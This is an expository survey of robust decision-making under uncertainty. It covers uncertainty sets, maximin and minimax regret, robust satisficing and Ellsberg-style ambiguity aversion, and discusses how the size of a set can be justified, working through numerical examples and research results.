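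This gain is in true revenue, and it doesn't contradict Lam's theorem, which concerns large samples. In a simulation where the producer had to estimate the balance of penalties from ten past outcomes, Pinson found that the best radius closed 40% of the gap between the ordinary strategy and one that used the true balance. With 40 outcomes, the gain from the same type of set was close to zero. Even with ten outcomes, too large a radius lost money. Pinson also chose the best radius with hindsight, which a real producer couldn't do.

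### Robust training that changes nothing

In machine learning, the decision is often a classifier, and the data it meets in use may differ from its training data. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, showed that a common form of robust training gives no protection against this. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the training examples, and an adversary may re-weight the examples within a total variation radius $r$. The adversary shifts weight from examples the classifier gets right to those it gets wrong, so the worst-case error rate is $e+r$, up to a limit of 1. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore selects the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

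The same holds for KL and other divergence balls, because the loss takes only two values and the worst case depends only on $e$. Hu and colleagues extend the result to common smooth training losses when the model is flexible enough. Robust training then lowers the certificate but not the accuracy, much as in the newsvendor problem with unbounded demand.

One proposal is to restrict the adversary to re-weighting whole groups of examples. This can change which classifier the agent chooses. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 30% of a minority group making up 10% of the data and on 2% of everyone else, while a second is wrong on 8% of both groups. The first has an overall error of 4.8%, so it is better under the nominal model. If the adversary can raise the minority's share to 50%, the first classifier's error rises to 16% while the second's stays at 8%. The agent then prefers the second, which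 has a nominal error 3.2 percentage points higher.

A large neural network can fit every training example perfectly, and then the adversary cannot raise its training loss above zero by re-weighting the examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group-based robust training helped when they also regularized the network strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy remained high.

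Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled the WILDS benchmark from data shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and different groups of people. On a dataset of online comments, group-based robust training raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56% to 70%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.9%. On most of the other datasets, it didn't beat ordinary training. For tissue slides from an unseen hospital, accuracy was 68.4% with robust training and 70.3% with ordinary training, a difference well within the variation between runs. For animals photographed by unseen cameras, robust training lowered the score averaged over species from 31.0 to 23.9.

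Unlike the other two datasets, the comments dataset had all of its groups in the training data, so re-weighting those groups could represent the shift. Re-weighting known hospitals cannot represent a new one with different staining. The uncertainty set therefore left out the shift that occurred, and the agent gave up performance to protect against other shifts.

More recent work on tabular data reached a similar conclusion. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared tens of thousands of model configurations in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a revised version of a 2023 study, and found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones under natural shifts. The most common shifts changed the relation between the inputs and the outcome, while much of the research had focused on changes in the inputs alone. Model type and tuning affected performance more than the choice of uncertainty set or its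 radius.

### When extreme pessimism does harm

In reinforcement learning, a very large uncertainty set can leave an agent worse off than no robustness at all. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a worst-case learning rule that values each action by the lowest return it could lead to. The agent lowers this value after a bad outcome but never raises it after a good one, so one unlucky outcome can lower it permanently. Chris Gaskett tested the rule in *Reinforcement Learning under Circumstances Beyond Its Control* (2003), using a simulated grid with a cliff, where chance sometimes interferes with the agent's moves. The rule's extreme pessimism could make the agent perform worse than one using ordinary learning in the same world.

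The rule depends on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are. If the agent falls over the edge on one trip in a hundred along one path and on every second trip along another, both paths have the same worst outcome, so the rule doesn't favor the safer one. An agent following the rule may even choose the more dangerous path if the fall there comes a few steps later and is therefore discounted more.

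## Can the cost be cut without giving up the protection?

Some excess caution can be removed without weakening the worst-case guarantee. Maximin ranks policies only by their worst result, so an agent that finds several policies tied on that measure may pick any of them, even one that does worse than another under every other model. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes a tie-breaking rule. Among the policies with the highest worst-case return, the agent picks one that no other policy dominates, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. Suppose the project agent had a third option that paid 2 in the worst case and more whenever losses were less likely. Maximin would rank this option equal to the safe one, and the tie-breaking rule would select it. The designer still has to choose the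 set of models.

The project and the safe option are not tied, so any saving there has to come from changing the set or the rule.

### Sets that only have to support the certificate

As with single decisions, a certificate for a robust MDP can hold without coverage, because the agent needs only the average of $V$, the value of the next state. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, use this to make the sets smaller. They start with a prior belief about the transition probabilities, update it on the data, and require of each set only that

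$$\Pr\Big(\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\le\sum_{s'}P^*(s')V(s')\ \Big|\ \text{data}\Big)\ge 1-\frac{\delta}{SA},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Even a set with a single member can meet this condition, if that member gives the next state a low enough average value.

The difficulty is that $V$ depends on the sets. The paper's algorithm starts with the value function of the average model, builds small sets that work for it, and solves the robust problem. If the resulting value function violates the condition, the algorithm adds it to a list, builds the smallest L1 balls that work for every function on the list, and solves the problem again. The algorithm may never finish, but the designer can stop it at any time and instead use balls that contain the true model with the required probability.

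Russel and Petrik tested the method on a simulated land manager who decides when to control an invasive species. The gap between the certificate and the best possible return was almost half as large as with ordinary Bayesian balls, which did better than balls built from Hoeffding's inequality. The return is still guaranteed with 95% probability, but this is now a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior, which the designer has to choose along with $\delta$. The method was also still too cautious, since its certificates failed in almost no runs when a 5% failure rate would have been acceptable. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the correction for the number of states, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

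For single decisions, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, keep coverage but drop every restriction that does not affect the payoff. They use part of the data to find a trial decision $\bar x$, and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound $\alpha$ on its expected payoff. The uncertainty set is then

$$\mathcal U=\{P:\mathbb E_P[f(\bar x,\xi)]\ge\alpha\}.$$

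In the earlier example, a clerk had sorted the project's record into 20 categories, so the chi-square rule required 175 attempts. If the agent uses the project as the trial decision and Hoeffding's inequality for the bound, it needs only 54 attempts in the second part of the data, however many categories there are. Under the split that Schuurmans and Patrinos suggest, it needs 95 attempts in total.

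The certificate still holds at the chosen confidence level for whatever decision the agent takes, and it approaches the true optimal value as data accumulate. But the set gives a much tighter certificate for the trial decision than for its rivals. If a second project's failures were unrelated to the first's, the set would include the possibility that the second project always fails, so that project's certificate would be −20 even if its record were excellent. The designer also has to choose the confidence level and how to split the data.

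### Sets shaped to the problem

An ordinary L1 ball treats an error in the probability of a disastrous state like an error in the probability of a mediocre one. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, give each next state a weight $w_{s'}$ and limit the weighted sum

$$\sum_{s'}w_{s'}\,|P(s')-P_0(s')|\le r .$$

In their solution, each state's weight is proportional to the distance between its value and a central value, so changing the probability of a very good or very bad state uses up more of the adversary's radius. If five next states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 : 2, with the zero replaced by a tiny number. At the same radius, the bound on how much the adversary can lower the average value falls by 29%. The designer then recalculates the radius for the new shape to restore the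 confidence level.

They tried this on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which the agent can collect a small reward downstream or swim against the current towards a large one. With 100 samples for each state and action, the return guaranteed at 95% confidence rose from 2,278 to 21,591 for Bayesian L1 balls. It rose only from 490 to 655 for L1 balls based on Hoeffding's inequality, and did not rise for those based on Bernstein's inequality. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so they don't show how much more the agent would earn. The weights also require a rough estimate of the value function. A Bayesian designer may take that estimate from the same data, but the non-Bayesian bounds assume the weights are fixed in advance.

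The shape of the uncertainty set also matters if the data form clusters. If demand is usually near 20 or near 80, a single interval that covers both also protects against a demand of 50, which rarely occurs. Designers can use a union of smaller sets instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly when planning ahead. With three clusters, a 12-hour plan in half-hour steps has $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion, combinations. *On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky, 2025) replaces this enumeration with a single optimization problem. The paper also proposes an objective that mixes the worst single outcome with a worst-case average, which gave less conservative plans in its simulations. A plan built on the mixed objective no longer has the best possible result in the single worst outcome.

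### Errors that cannot all happen at once

Under rectangularity, the adversary could give the drone a headwind in both directions. Shie Mannor, Ofir Mebel and Huan Xu proposed limiting how many times the world may deviate from the nominal model, much as Bertsimas and Sim's budget does for a single decision. In the earlier 20-step example, limiting the adversary to three steps lowers the worst-case probability of failure from 0.89 to 0.28. The designer has to choose the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if the world deviates more often than that.

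Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through shared causes, such as a patient's genes, which affect the transitions from every state of health. They write each transition distribution as a mixture of a few factors with fixed weights, $P_{sa}=\sum_i u_i(s,a)\,w_i$, and let the adversary choose each factor $w_i$ from its own set $\mathcal W_i$. The resulting problem is efficiently solvable and has a deterministic optimal policy.

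They tested the model on a simulated treatment problem in which a doctor chooses among three drug doses. Returns are scaled so the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. The table shows the results when each probability may be wrong by up to 0.09. The last column gives the average over 10,000 random models with independent errors up to that size.

| Policy | Nominal model | Worst case, factor set | Worst case, rectangular set | Random models |
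|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 35.6 | 31.5 | not reported |
| Robust, factor set | 92.9 | 36.6 | not reported | 73.8 |
| Robust, rectangular set | 89.6 | not reported | 38.7 | 64.9 |

The factor policy did better than the rectangular one under the nominal model and under random errors. But it gave up 7.1 points of nominal return to gain only 0.9 in its own worst case, while the rectangular policy gave up 10.4 to gain 7.2. In a second test, on machine repair, planning for the uncertainty did not change the factor policy, which was the same as the nominal one at every error size and again beat the rectangular policy on average.

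It is doubtful that the links between states produced these savings. The robust Bellman equation for the factor model is

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u_i(s,a)\min_{w_i\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')\Big\}.$$

The inner minimum is the same in every state. An adversary that could choose the factors separately in each state would therefore choose the same ones every time, so the worst case equals that of a rectangular set built from the same factors. This requires that rewards do not depend on the next state, so it doesn't contradict Grand-Clément's theorem that only rectangular sets work for every choice of rewards. The two sets in the experiment also differed in size. The rectangular set let the adversary apply the error allowance for all three doses to the one the doctor uses, which allowed about 1.7 times as much error in that dose as the factor set did.

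The model also can't represent the drone's wind. Because the mixture weights can't be negative, a change in a factor that makes failure more likely on one leg can't make it less likely on the other. The designer has to choose both the number of factors and the size of the errors, and the guarantee covers only errors that follow the factors.

### Averaging over the set

A designer can also keep the set of models but maximize the average return over it instead of the minimum. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) does this by putting a probability distribution $\omega$ on the models. Suppose the designer of the project agent knows only that the loss probability is between 0.05 and 0.35. The project is then worth between −0.5 and 8.5, and maximin takes the safe option. If $\omega$ spreads its weight evenly over that range, the average loss probability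 is 0.2 and the project is worth 4, so the soft-robust agent chooses the project.

Derman and colleagues show that the soft-robust agent plans exactly as an ordinary agent would in the average model. This holds if the transition probabilities are drawn anew at every step, but not if one unknown model stays true throughout. Suppose an agent must cross a bridge twice, and the bridge is equally likely to be sound or broken. The average model gives each crossing a one-half chance of success, and so gives the whole trip a one-quarter chance. The true chance is one half, because both crossings succeed if the bridge is sound.

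They compared ordinary, robust and soft-robust agents on three simulated tasks, including balancing a pole whose length could differ from the one in training. The ordinary agent did best near the nominal length but much worse away from it. The robust agent was steady but earned less near the nominal length. The soft-robust agent scored between the two near that length and still beat the ordinary agent on longer poles. On a third task, swinging up a pendulum, they scored each agent by its best stretch of 200 episodes, which makes erratic agents look better than they are. They drew the weights $\omega$ at random, and other draws made the agent bolder or more cautious. The designer therefore has to choose a whole distribution instead of a radius, and loses the worst-case guarantee.

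Distributionally robust MDPs keep part of that guarantee. The agent plans for the worst distribution $\omega$ in a set, and the set can encode partial knowledge. If similar projects have an average loss probability of at most 0.15, the worst average payoff is $10-30\times0.15=5.5$, and the agent backs the project. This protects the average over many such projects, but a particular one may still have a loss probability of 0.35. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) shows how to solve such problems when the set combines knowledge about averages with a limit on a measure such as the Wasserstein distance. The method still assumes independence between states, so it does not help the drone.

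### Sets that move with the data

The delivery robot never learned whether its shortcut was good, because its caution kept it on the usual route. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by having the agent rebuild its uncertainty set after every episode and encouraging it to explore. The agent computes the worst-case value of each action and adds a random bonus, typically about a constant $\beta$ divided by the square root of the number of times it has tried the action.

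Suppose the usual route has a worst-case value of 7 and 2,000 trips on record, while the shortcut has a worst-case value of 5 and 20 trips. With $\beta=5$, the bonus is typically about 0.1 for the usual route and 1.1 for the shortcut. The robot then takes the shortcut on about 4% of trips, and less often as the record grows, unless the shortcut proves better than its worst case suggested.

The set's centre follows the observations as data arrive, but its radius stays fixed because recomputing the best radius after every episode would take too long. A fixed radius wastes data if the world never changes, but it leaves some protection if the world changes suddenly. Derman and colleagues report that the agent adapted to changes much faster than robust agents with fixed sets. During exploration, however, it takes actions that are not the best in the worst case, so the worst-case guarantee does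 not apply to every trip. The designer has to choose the radius, the prior and $\beta$.

### A target instead of a radius

Managers who cannot interpret a radius may still know what result they would accept. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the designer for a target payoff $\tau$, which can be the nominal plan's payoff minus a loss the designer is willing to bear. The agent looks for the decision with the smallest number $k$ such that

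$$\mathbb E_P[f(x,\xi)]\ge\tau-k\,D(P,P_0)\quad\text{for every distribution }P.$$

The agent therefore reaches the target if the nominal model is right, and falls short by at most $k$ per unit of distance if it is wrong. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) uses "soft" for the reverse arrangement, in which the designer fixes the loss per unit of distance and calculates the payoff. Gotoh and colleagues also used this arrangement.

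Suppose the farmer from the previous section, whose expected payoff of $x-x^2/2$ peaks at 0.5, sets a target of 0.45. If the average yield is below the estimate, the payoff falls by $x$ times the shortfall, so the smallest $k$ comes from planting as little as the target allows, which is 0.68 units. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes another version, in which the agent picks the decision that reaches the target over the widest range of models. Under this version, the farmer plants 0.95 units and earns at least 0.45 as long as the average yield is no more than 5% below the estimate. The same target can therefore lead to quite different amounts of caution.

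In this example, a maximin farmer would make the same choices with Wasserstein radii of 0.32 and 0.05. But Kurtz and van Parys construct problems in which a satisficing decision is not the maximin choice at any radius, so for every radius some other decision has a better worst case.

The project example shows a weakness of using a target alone. The agent takes the safe option if the target is 2, which that option always meets, but backs the project if the target is 2.1, which the safe option never meets. Unless the designer adjusts the target to the amount of data, the agent makes the same choice whether the loss rate of one in ten comes from ten attempts or ten thousand. This method no longer has a confidence level, and it guarantees only that the agent's shortfall will grow slowly.

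In tests on portfolios and on stocking a network of warehouses, Long and colleagues nevertheless found that satisficing improved performance on new data by several measures. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), satisficing solutions dominated maximin solutions in these tests, and satisficing generally did better in prediction tasks too when cross-validation chose both the target and the radius. Sim et al. (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, found the largest gains when data were scarce. Sim co-wrote both experimental papers, so tests by others would be useful. A newer version of satisficing, in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), limits how badly the actual outcome misses the target when a prediction is wrong, whereas the original limits only the expected shortfall.

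### Regret instead of the worst case

Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 to compare each decision with the best one the agent could have made. The shortfall is called regret, and minimax regret chooses the decision whose largest regret is smallest. If the loss probability is between 0.05 and 0.35, the project's largest regret is 2.5, because at 0.35 the project is worth −0.5 and the safe option is worth 2. The safe option's largest regret is 6.5, because at 0.05 the project is worth 8.5. Between these two options, minimax regret therefore chooses the project, while maximin chooses the safe option. If the agent could choose the project with probability 0.72 and the safe option otherwise, its largest regret would fall to 1.8.

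The answer depends on whom the agent is compared with. The calculation above uses what economists call *ex ante* regret, which compares the agent with someone who knows the loss probability. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) studies *ex post* regret, which compares the agent with someone who knows the outcome. By this measure, a failed project causes a regret of 22, and a missed success a regret of 8. The largest expected regret is $0.35\times22=7.7$ for the project and $0.95\times8=7.6$ for the safe option, so the agent chooses the safe option by a narrow margin.

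*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) compares the rules for a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 10, with distance based on an average of squared distances, so the radius does affect the best order here.

| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit in the ball | Highest expected profit in the ball | Largest regret |
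|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 116.6 | 167.4 | 206.1 | 6.0 |
| Maximin | 111.5 | 167.6 | 204.5 | 8.8 |
| Minimax regret | 125.5 | 166.6 | 206.4 | 3.1 |

Minimax regret gives up only 0.6% of the worst-case profit and cuts the largest regret by almost two thirds. But it orders more than the nominal plan, does worse than that plan in the worst case, and orders even more as the set's radius grows. Kurtz and van Parys object to this kind of behaviour because a larger set is supposed to represent more doubt. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that running out of a cheap, profitable product is the bigger mistake, and that the rule becomes cautious when papers cost more.

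In many problems, minimax regret leads to the same choice as the nominal model. For smooth problems with a single best decision, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that a small radius moves the regret-minimizing decision much less than it moves the maximin one. If the payoff is quadratic, as it is for the farmer, the nominal decision minimizes regret at every radius, so the farmer always plants one unit. The project agent compares the midpoint of its range of loss probabilities with the break-even value of 0.267, so widening the range equally in both directions does not change its choice.

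An agent that minimizes regret can also accept risks that a worst-case planner would refuse. Suppose again that the project could lose 200, with a probability between zero and some upper limit, and that the ordinary loss probability is 0.1. A maximin agent drops the project when the limit exceeds 2.4%, while a minimax-regret agent drops it only when the limit exceeds 4.8%. At a limit of 4%, the minimax-regret agent backs a project whose expected payoff could be as low as −1.4. It still has a guarantee on how far its decision can fall short of the best one, but no longer has maximin's guarantee on how bad the result can be.

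The designer still has to choose the set and decide when the adversary moves. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) considers a learner who does not know how reliable its data source is. If the adversary can choose the reliability after seeing each sample, the learner's largest regret stays the same however much data it collects, so the analysis fixes the reliability beforehand. Regret can also be hard to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that even evaluating the regret of one decision is intractable for some piecewise-linear problems that are easy to solve under maximin, though they give an approximation that works well in their tests.

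Kurtz and van Parys try to avoid choosing a radius. At each radius, they measure how far a decision's worst case falls below the best worst case possible, and they control this gap at all radii together. If the gaps are measured in units of payoff, the project's largest gap is 22, at the radius where it is certain to fail, and the safe option's is 5, at radius zero, so the agent takes the safe option. It would back the project if the designer ruled out radii above one third, but ruling them out is again a choice of how much to guard against.

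## On what grounds can a designer set the size when data do not settle it?

Suppose the project agent has a record of 20,000 attempts, of which one in ten lost 20, and an engineer points out that the project could also lose 20,000, though this has never happened. If the large loss has probability $q$ and replaces a win, the project is worth $7-20{,}010q$, which beats the safe option if $q$ is below about 1 in 4,000.

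A record of 20,000 attempts without a large loss gives an upper limit on $q$ of 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence and 1 in 2,900 at 99.9%. The agent therefore backs the project at 95% and refuses it at 99.9%, and statistical theory gives no reason to prefer either level. Both limits also assume that future attempts will resemble past ones. If the large loss can happen only in a drought, and all 20,000 attempts took place in wet years, they provide almost no evidence about it. Decision theorists have looked for other grounds for choosing.

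### Maxmin expected utility

The best-known justification of maximin comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it in 1989 from conditions on an agent's preferences. Economists call the result maxmin expected utility. The usual motivation is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red to win 10, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow" for the same prize. No single probability for red fits both choices, since the first requires red to be less likely than black and the second requires it to be more likely. A maximin agent that allows any share of red from zero to two thirds makes both choices. It values the bet on black at 3.33 and the bet on red at 0, and it values "red or yellow" at 6.67 and "black or yellow" at 3.33.

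Epstein and Schneider (2010) explain in *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* that Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced the independence axiom of expected utility with two weaker conditions. First, an agent that is indifferent between two bets likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. Second, mixing both options with the same sure payoff leaves their ranking unchanged. An agent that meets these and some routine conditions acts as if it used maximin over some set of distributions.

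The theorem doesn't determine which set of distributions the agent should use. A set with a single member satisfies the conditions, and so does the set of all distributions, so the axioms support the form of the rule but no particular size. Epstein and Schneider use this freedom to answer the charge that the rule is paranoid. If an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, the agent may consider only probabilities of drawing red between one third and two thirds, but it then needs a reason for choosing that interval.

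In ordinary expected utility, the probabilities express what the agent believes and the utilities express what it wants. Under maximin, the set of probabilities can also reflect the agent's attitude to uncertainty, because one agent is more averse to ambiguity than another exactly when it has the same utilities and a larger set. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, imagines someone who knows nothing about an urn but uses only probabilities of black between 0.25 and 0.75. This person may have some further belief about the urn or may tolerate uncertainty well, and we can't tell which from the model.

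An expert who supplies the set may already have added a safety margin when reporting that the large loss has a probability of at most 1 in 3,000, and a designer who uses the set without knowing this may add another. Asking for every distribution consistent with the evidence would remove the expert's taste for caution, but it would make the set far too large. Hill notes that even a million draws from an urn, half of them black, strictly rule out only the all-black and all-white urns.

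Another approach, the "smooth ambiguity" model, separates belief from taste by giving each candidate distribution a probability and representing the agent's caution with a separate function. Hill objects that someone who could supply those probabilities could use them to average the candidates into a single distribution and apply ordinary expected utility.

### Two objections from monetary policy

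In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims objected to economists who recommended maximin to central banks. One of his objections was that maximin violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. An agent that applies maximin separately to each choice can therefore accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

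Ellsberg's urn shows how an agent that plans for the worst case can end up with less than it could have had for certain. Suppose a third of the balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent is first offered either 10 on black, or 10 on red plus a sure 1. It takes black, because the worst-case expected payoff is 3.33 rather than 1. For the same draw, it is then offered either 10 on "red or yellow", or 10 on "black or yellow" plus a sure 1. It takes "red or yellow", because the worst-case expected payoff is 6.67 rather than 4.33. Its two bets pay 10 in total whatever colour is drawn, which is 2 less than the two it refused would have paid.

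Hill replies that such arguments usually assume that a rational person has a single price for both buying and selling a bet. Someone who knows that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and 20 white ones might pay up to 10 cents for a one-dollar bet on black, and sell it for no less than 80 cents. Nobody can combine such prices into a sure loss. Hill's reply covers bets bought and sold for cash, but not the pair of choices above. The agent avoids that loss only by considering both choices together, which shows that the refused pair pays 12 for certain. A designer therefore has to apply the set to whole plans instead of single decisions.

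Sims also complained that the studies guarded against minor errors and ignored major ones. They allowed for mistakes in the coefficients of linear models but assumed, for example, that a central bank could always stop a deflationary spiral. A KL ball around the project's record has the same flaw if it excludes losses that have never occurred. This is a criticism of how people use maximin, since the method doesn't force a designer to leave out the larger uncertainty. But to include it, the designer must choose a size for the part of the set with the least data.

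Sims would keep maximin as a way to produce probabilities for people to examine. An agent that guards against a large loss with a probability of up to 1 in 2,900 evaluates the project as if the probability were 1 in 2,900, and the designer can ask whether anyone believes that figure. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, made this check for four models in use at the European Central Bank. Guarding against all four reduced expected performance moderately, but a Bayesian would have to favour one of the models strongly to choose the same policy. The check is less useful for the drought, because the designer may have no considered belief to compare with the implied probability.

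### Information and sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept absurd behaviour over time, such as refusing free information. Suppose an agent will receive 10 if a ball drawn from an urn is yellow, and must also bet 10 on either black or red. Before the draw it prefers red, because "red or yellow" has a known probability of 2/3. If it first learns that the ball is not yellow, it switches to black, because the probability of black is now between 1/3 and 1, while that of red is between 0 and 2/3. Before the draw, the plan to switch has a worst-case value of 3.33, compared with 6.67 for betting on red, so the agent would pay up to 3.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

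An agent that sticks to its original plan avoids this but has another problem, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). Suppose the agent must decide in advance whether to buy the payment on yellow, and plans to bet on red if it buys and on black if it doesn't. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the purchase doesn't affect what either bet pays, yet the agent's choice still depends on whether it bought the payment.

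Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these are trade-offs, not mistakes. A theory can have only two of three properties in full: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes choices depend only on what can still happen, and it ensures that agents carry out their plans. The agent that refuses information does so to commit itself to red, and would have no reason to refuse if it could commit in another way. Siniscalchi does share some of the critics' misgivings about letting past costs matter.

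The most popular solution in applications is to restrict the sets so that plans and later choices agree. This is the rectangularity assumption of robust MDPs. In the urn example, making the agent's choices consistent would require the set to allow a probability of black as low as one ninth, although the agent knows that it is one third.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer a simpler explanation of Ellsberg's choices. They suggest that people often face opponents who can rig the odds, and carry the resulting habit over to urns that nobody has rigged. If so, the case for a large set is stronger when the agent faces an opponent than when it faces only chance. Klaus Nehring proposes instead that a rational agent seeks robustness, which depends on the context of a choice and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

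### Larger sets for higher stakes

Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, imagines a governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might reach nearby maize fields. Experts disagree somewhat about the probability, but 1 in 100,000 is a representative upper estimate, and the governor approves the factory. A second proposal, to grow genetically modified maize on the same land, has benefits and dangers a thousand times larger. Pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, because both depend on the same winds, but the governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

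Ordinary maximin can't reproduce this, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand never changes its choice. Hill instead gives the agent a nested family of sets, which contain more distributions as the required confidence rises. The agent evaluates each action by

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U_{s(x)}}\mathbb E_P[f(x,\xi)],\qquad \mathcal U_s\subseteq\mathcal U_{s'}\ \text{ if } s\le s',$$

where $s(x)$ is the stakes of action $x$. In the version Hill studies in detail, the stakes depend on the worst result the action could have.

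In one of Hill's examples, an urn contains a million balls. The governor is certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate at most ten. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. Using only what is certain, the governor values it at −$100,000 and refuses. For a bet a thousand times smaller, the governor relies on the advisers because the stakes are lower, and values it at about $9,990. If the governor used the same set for both bets, the smaller one would be valued at −$100.

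The proposal also separates belief from taste. Experts supply the beliefs, as nested sets that might range from the views of a few leading scientists to those of the whole field. The policy maker decides how much confidence each level of stakes requires, such as 99.9% for a component in a nuclear reactor and 95% for a similar one in a smelting plant.

Under this rule, the designer chooses the function that links stakes to confidence instead of choosing the size directly. For the project with a possible loss of 20,000, the agent refuses if the designer requires 99.9% confidence and accepts if 99% is enough. The rule does require consistency, so a designer who accepts 95% for a loss of 20,000 can't demand 99% for a loss of 20. It can also reduce how much the agent gives up overall by being cautious, because most everyday decisions need only a small set. But this benefit disappears if almost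 every action could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, because the worst possible result determines the stakes.

Splitting a decision into parts causes the opposite problem. The governor could approve a thousand factories one at a time, each on the 1-in-100,000 estimate, even though together they risk as much as the modified maize. If one shift in the wind would damage all the fields, the separate approvals are no safer. An agent that makes many small decisions would have to measure the stakes of its whole policy.

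The nested sets for a drought would also have to come from judgement, since the record has no droughts. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) extends the theory to surprises such as crises, after which the agent gives up the beliefs it is least confident in. That helps the agent revise its sets after a catastrophe, but it doesn't help the agent choose them before the first one.

### Doubt among the models and doubt about all of them

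The designer may be unsure which of several models is right, or may suspect that all of them are wrong. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, call the first ambiguity and the second misspecification, and use separate parameters for them. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a criterion from axioms that combines the two. The agent starts with a set $\mathcal Q$ of "structured" models, which have some substantive reasoning behind them, and treats each as an approximation. With KL divergence as the measure of error, it values an action at

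$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\min_P\{\mathbb E_P[f]+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\}=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\left(-\kappa\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{-f/\kappa}]\right).$$

Here $\kappa$ scales the adversary's penalty for departing from the structured models, as $1/\lambda$ does in the method of Gotoh and colleagues, so a smaller $\kappa$ makes the agent more cautious. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the agent trusts the models completely and uses ordinary maximin over $\mathcal Q$.

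Separating the two kinds of doubt helps because more data can shrink $\mathcal Q$ but may do little to show that any model in it will hold under new conditions. However, the designer now has two choices to make.

Suppose the engineers' most pessimistic model gives the large loss a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under that model, the project is worth 5 if the agent does not fear misspecification. If it does, it backs the project only when $\kappa$ is above about 12,400. If every structured model gives the large loss a probability of zero, the threshold falls to about 13.7, the same as if the ordinary loss of 20 were the only possible loss, because the adversary's penalty for introducing the large loss is infinite. An agent with this form of fear that all its models are wrong therefore does not guard against an event that all of them exclude.

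A designer can set $\kappa$ with the detection-error probabilities of Anderson and colleagues, but their cut-off is itself a convention.

### Letting the record set the concern

Both proposals leave the fear of misspecification as a fixed attitude. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, has the agent adjust it to how well its models have explained the past. The agent averages the robust values of its structured models, weighted by ordinary Bayesian beliefs, instead of taking the worst. After $t$ observations, it sets the price to

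$$\kappa_t=\frac{c\,t}{\mathrm{LLR}_t},$$

where $\mathrm{LLR}_t$ is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the record is under the best model in a much wider class than under the best structured model. A poor fit lowers the price and makes the agent more cautious.

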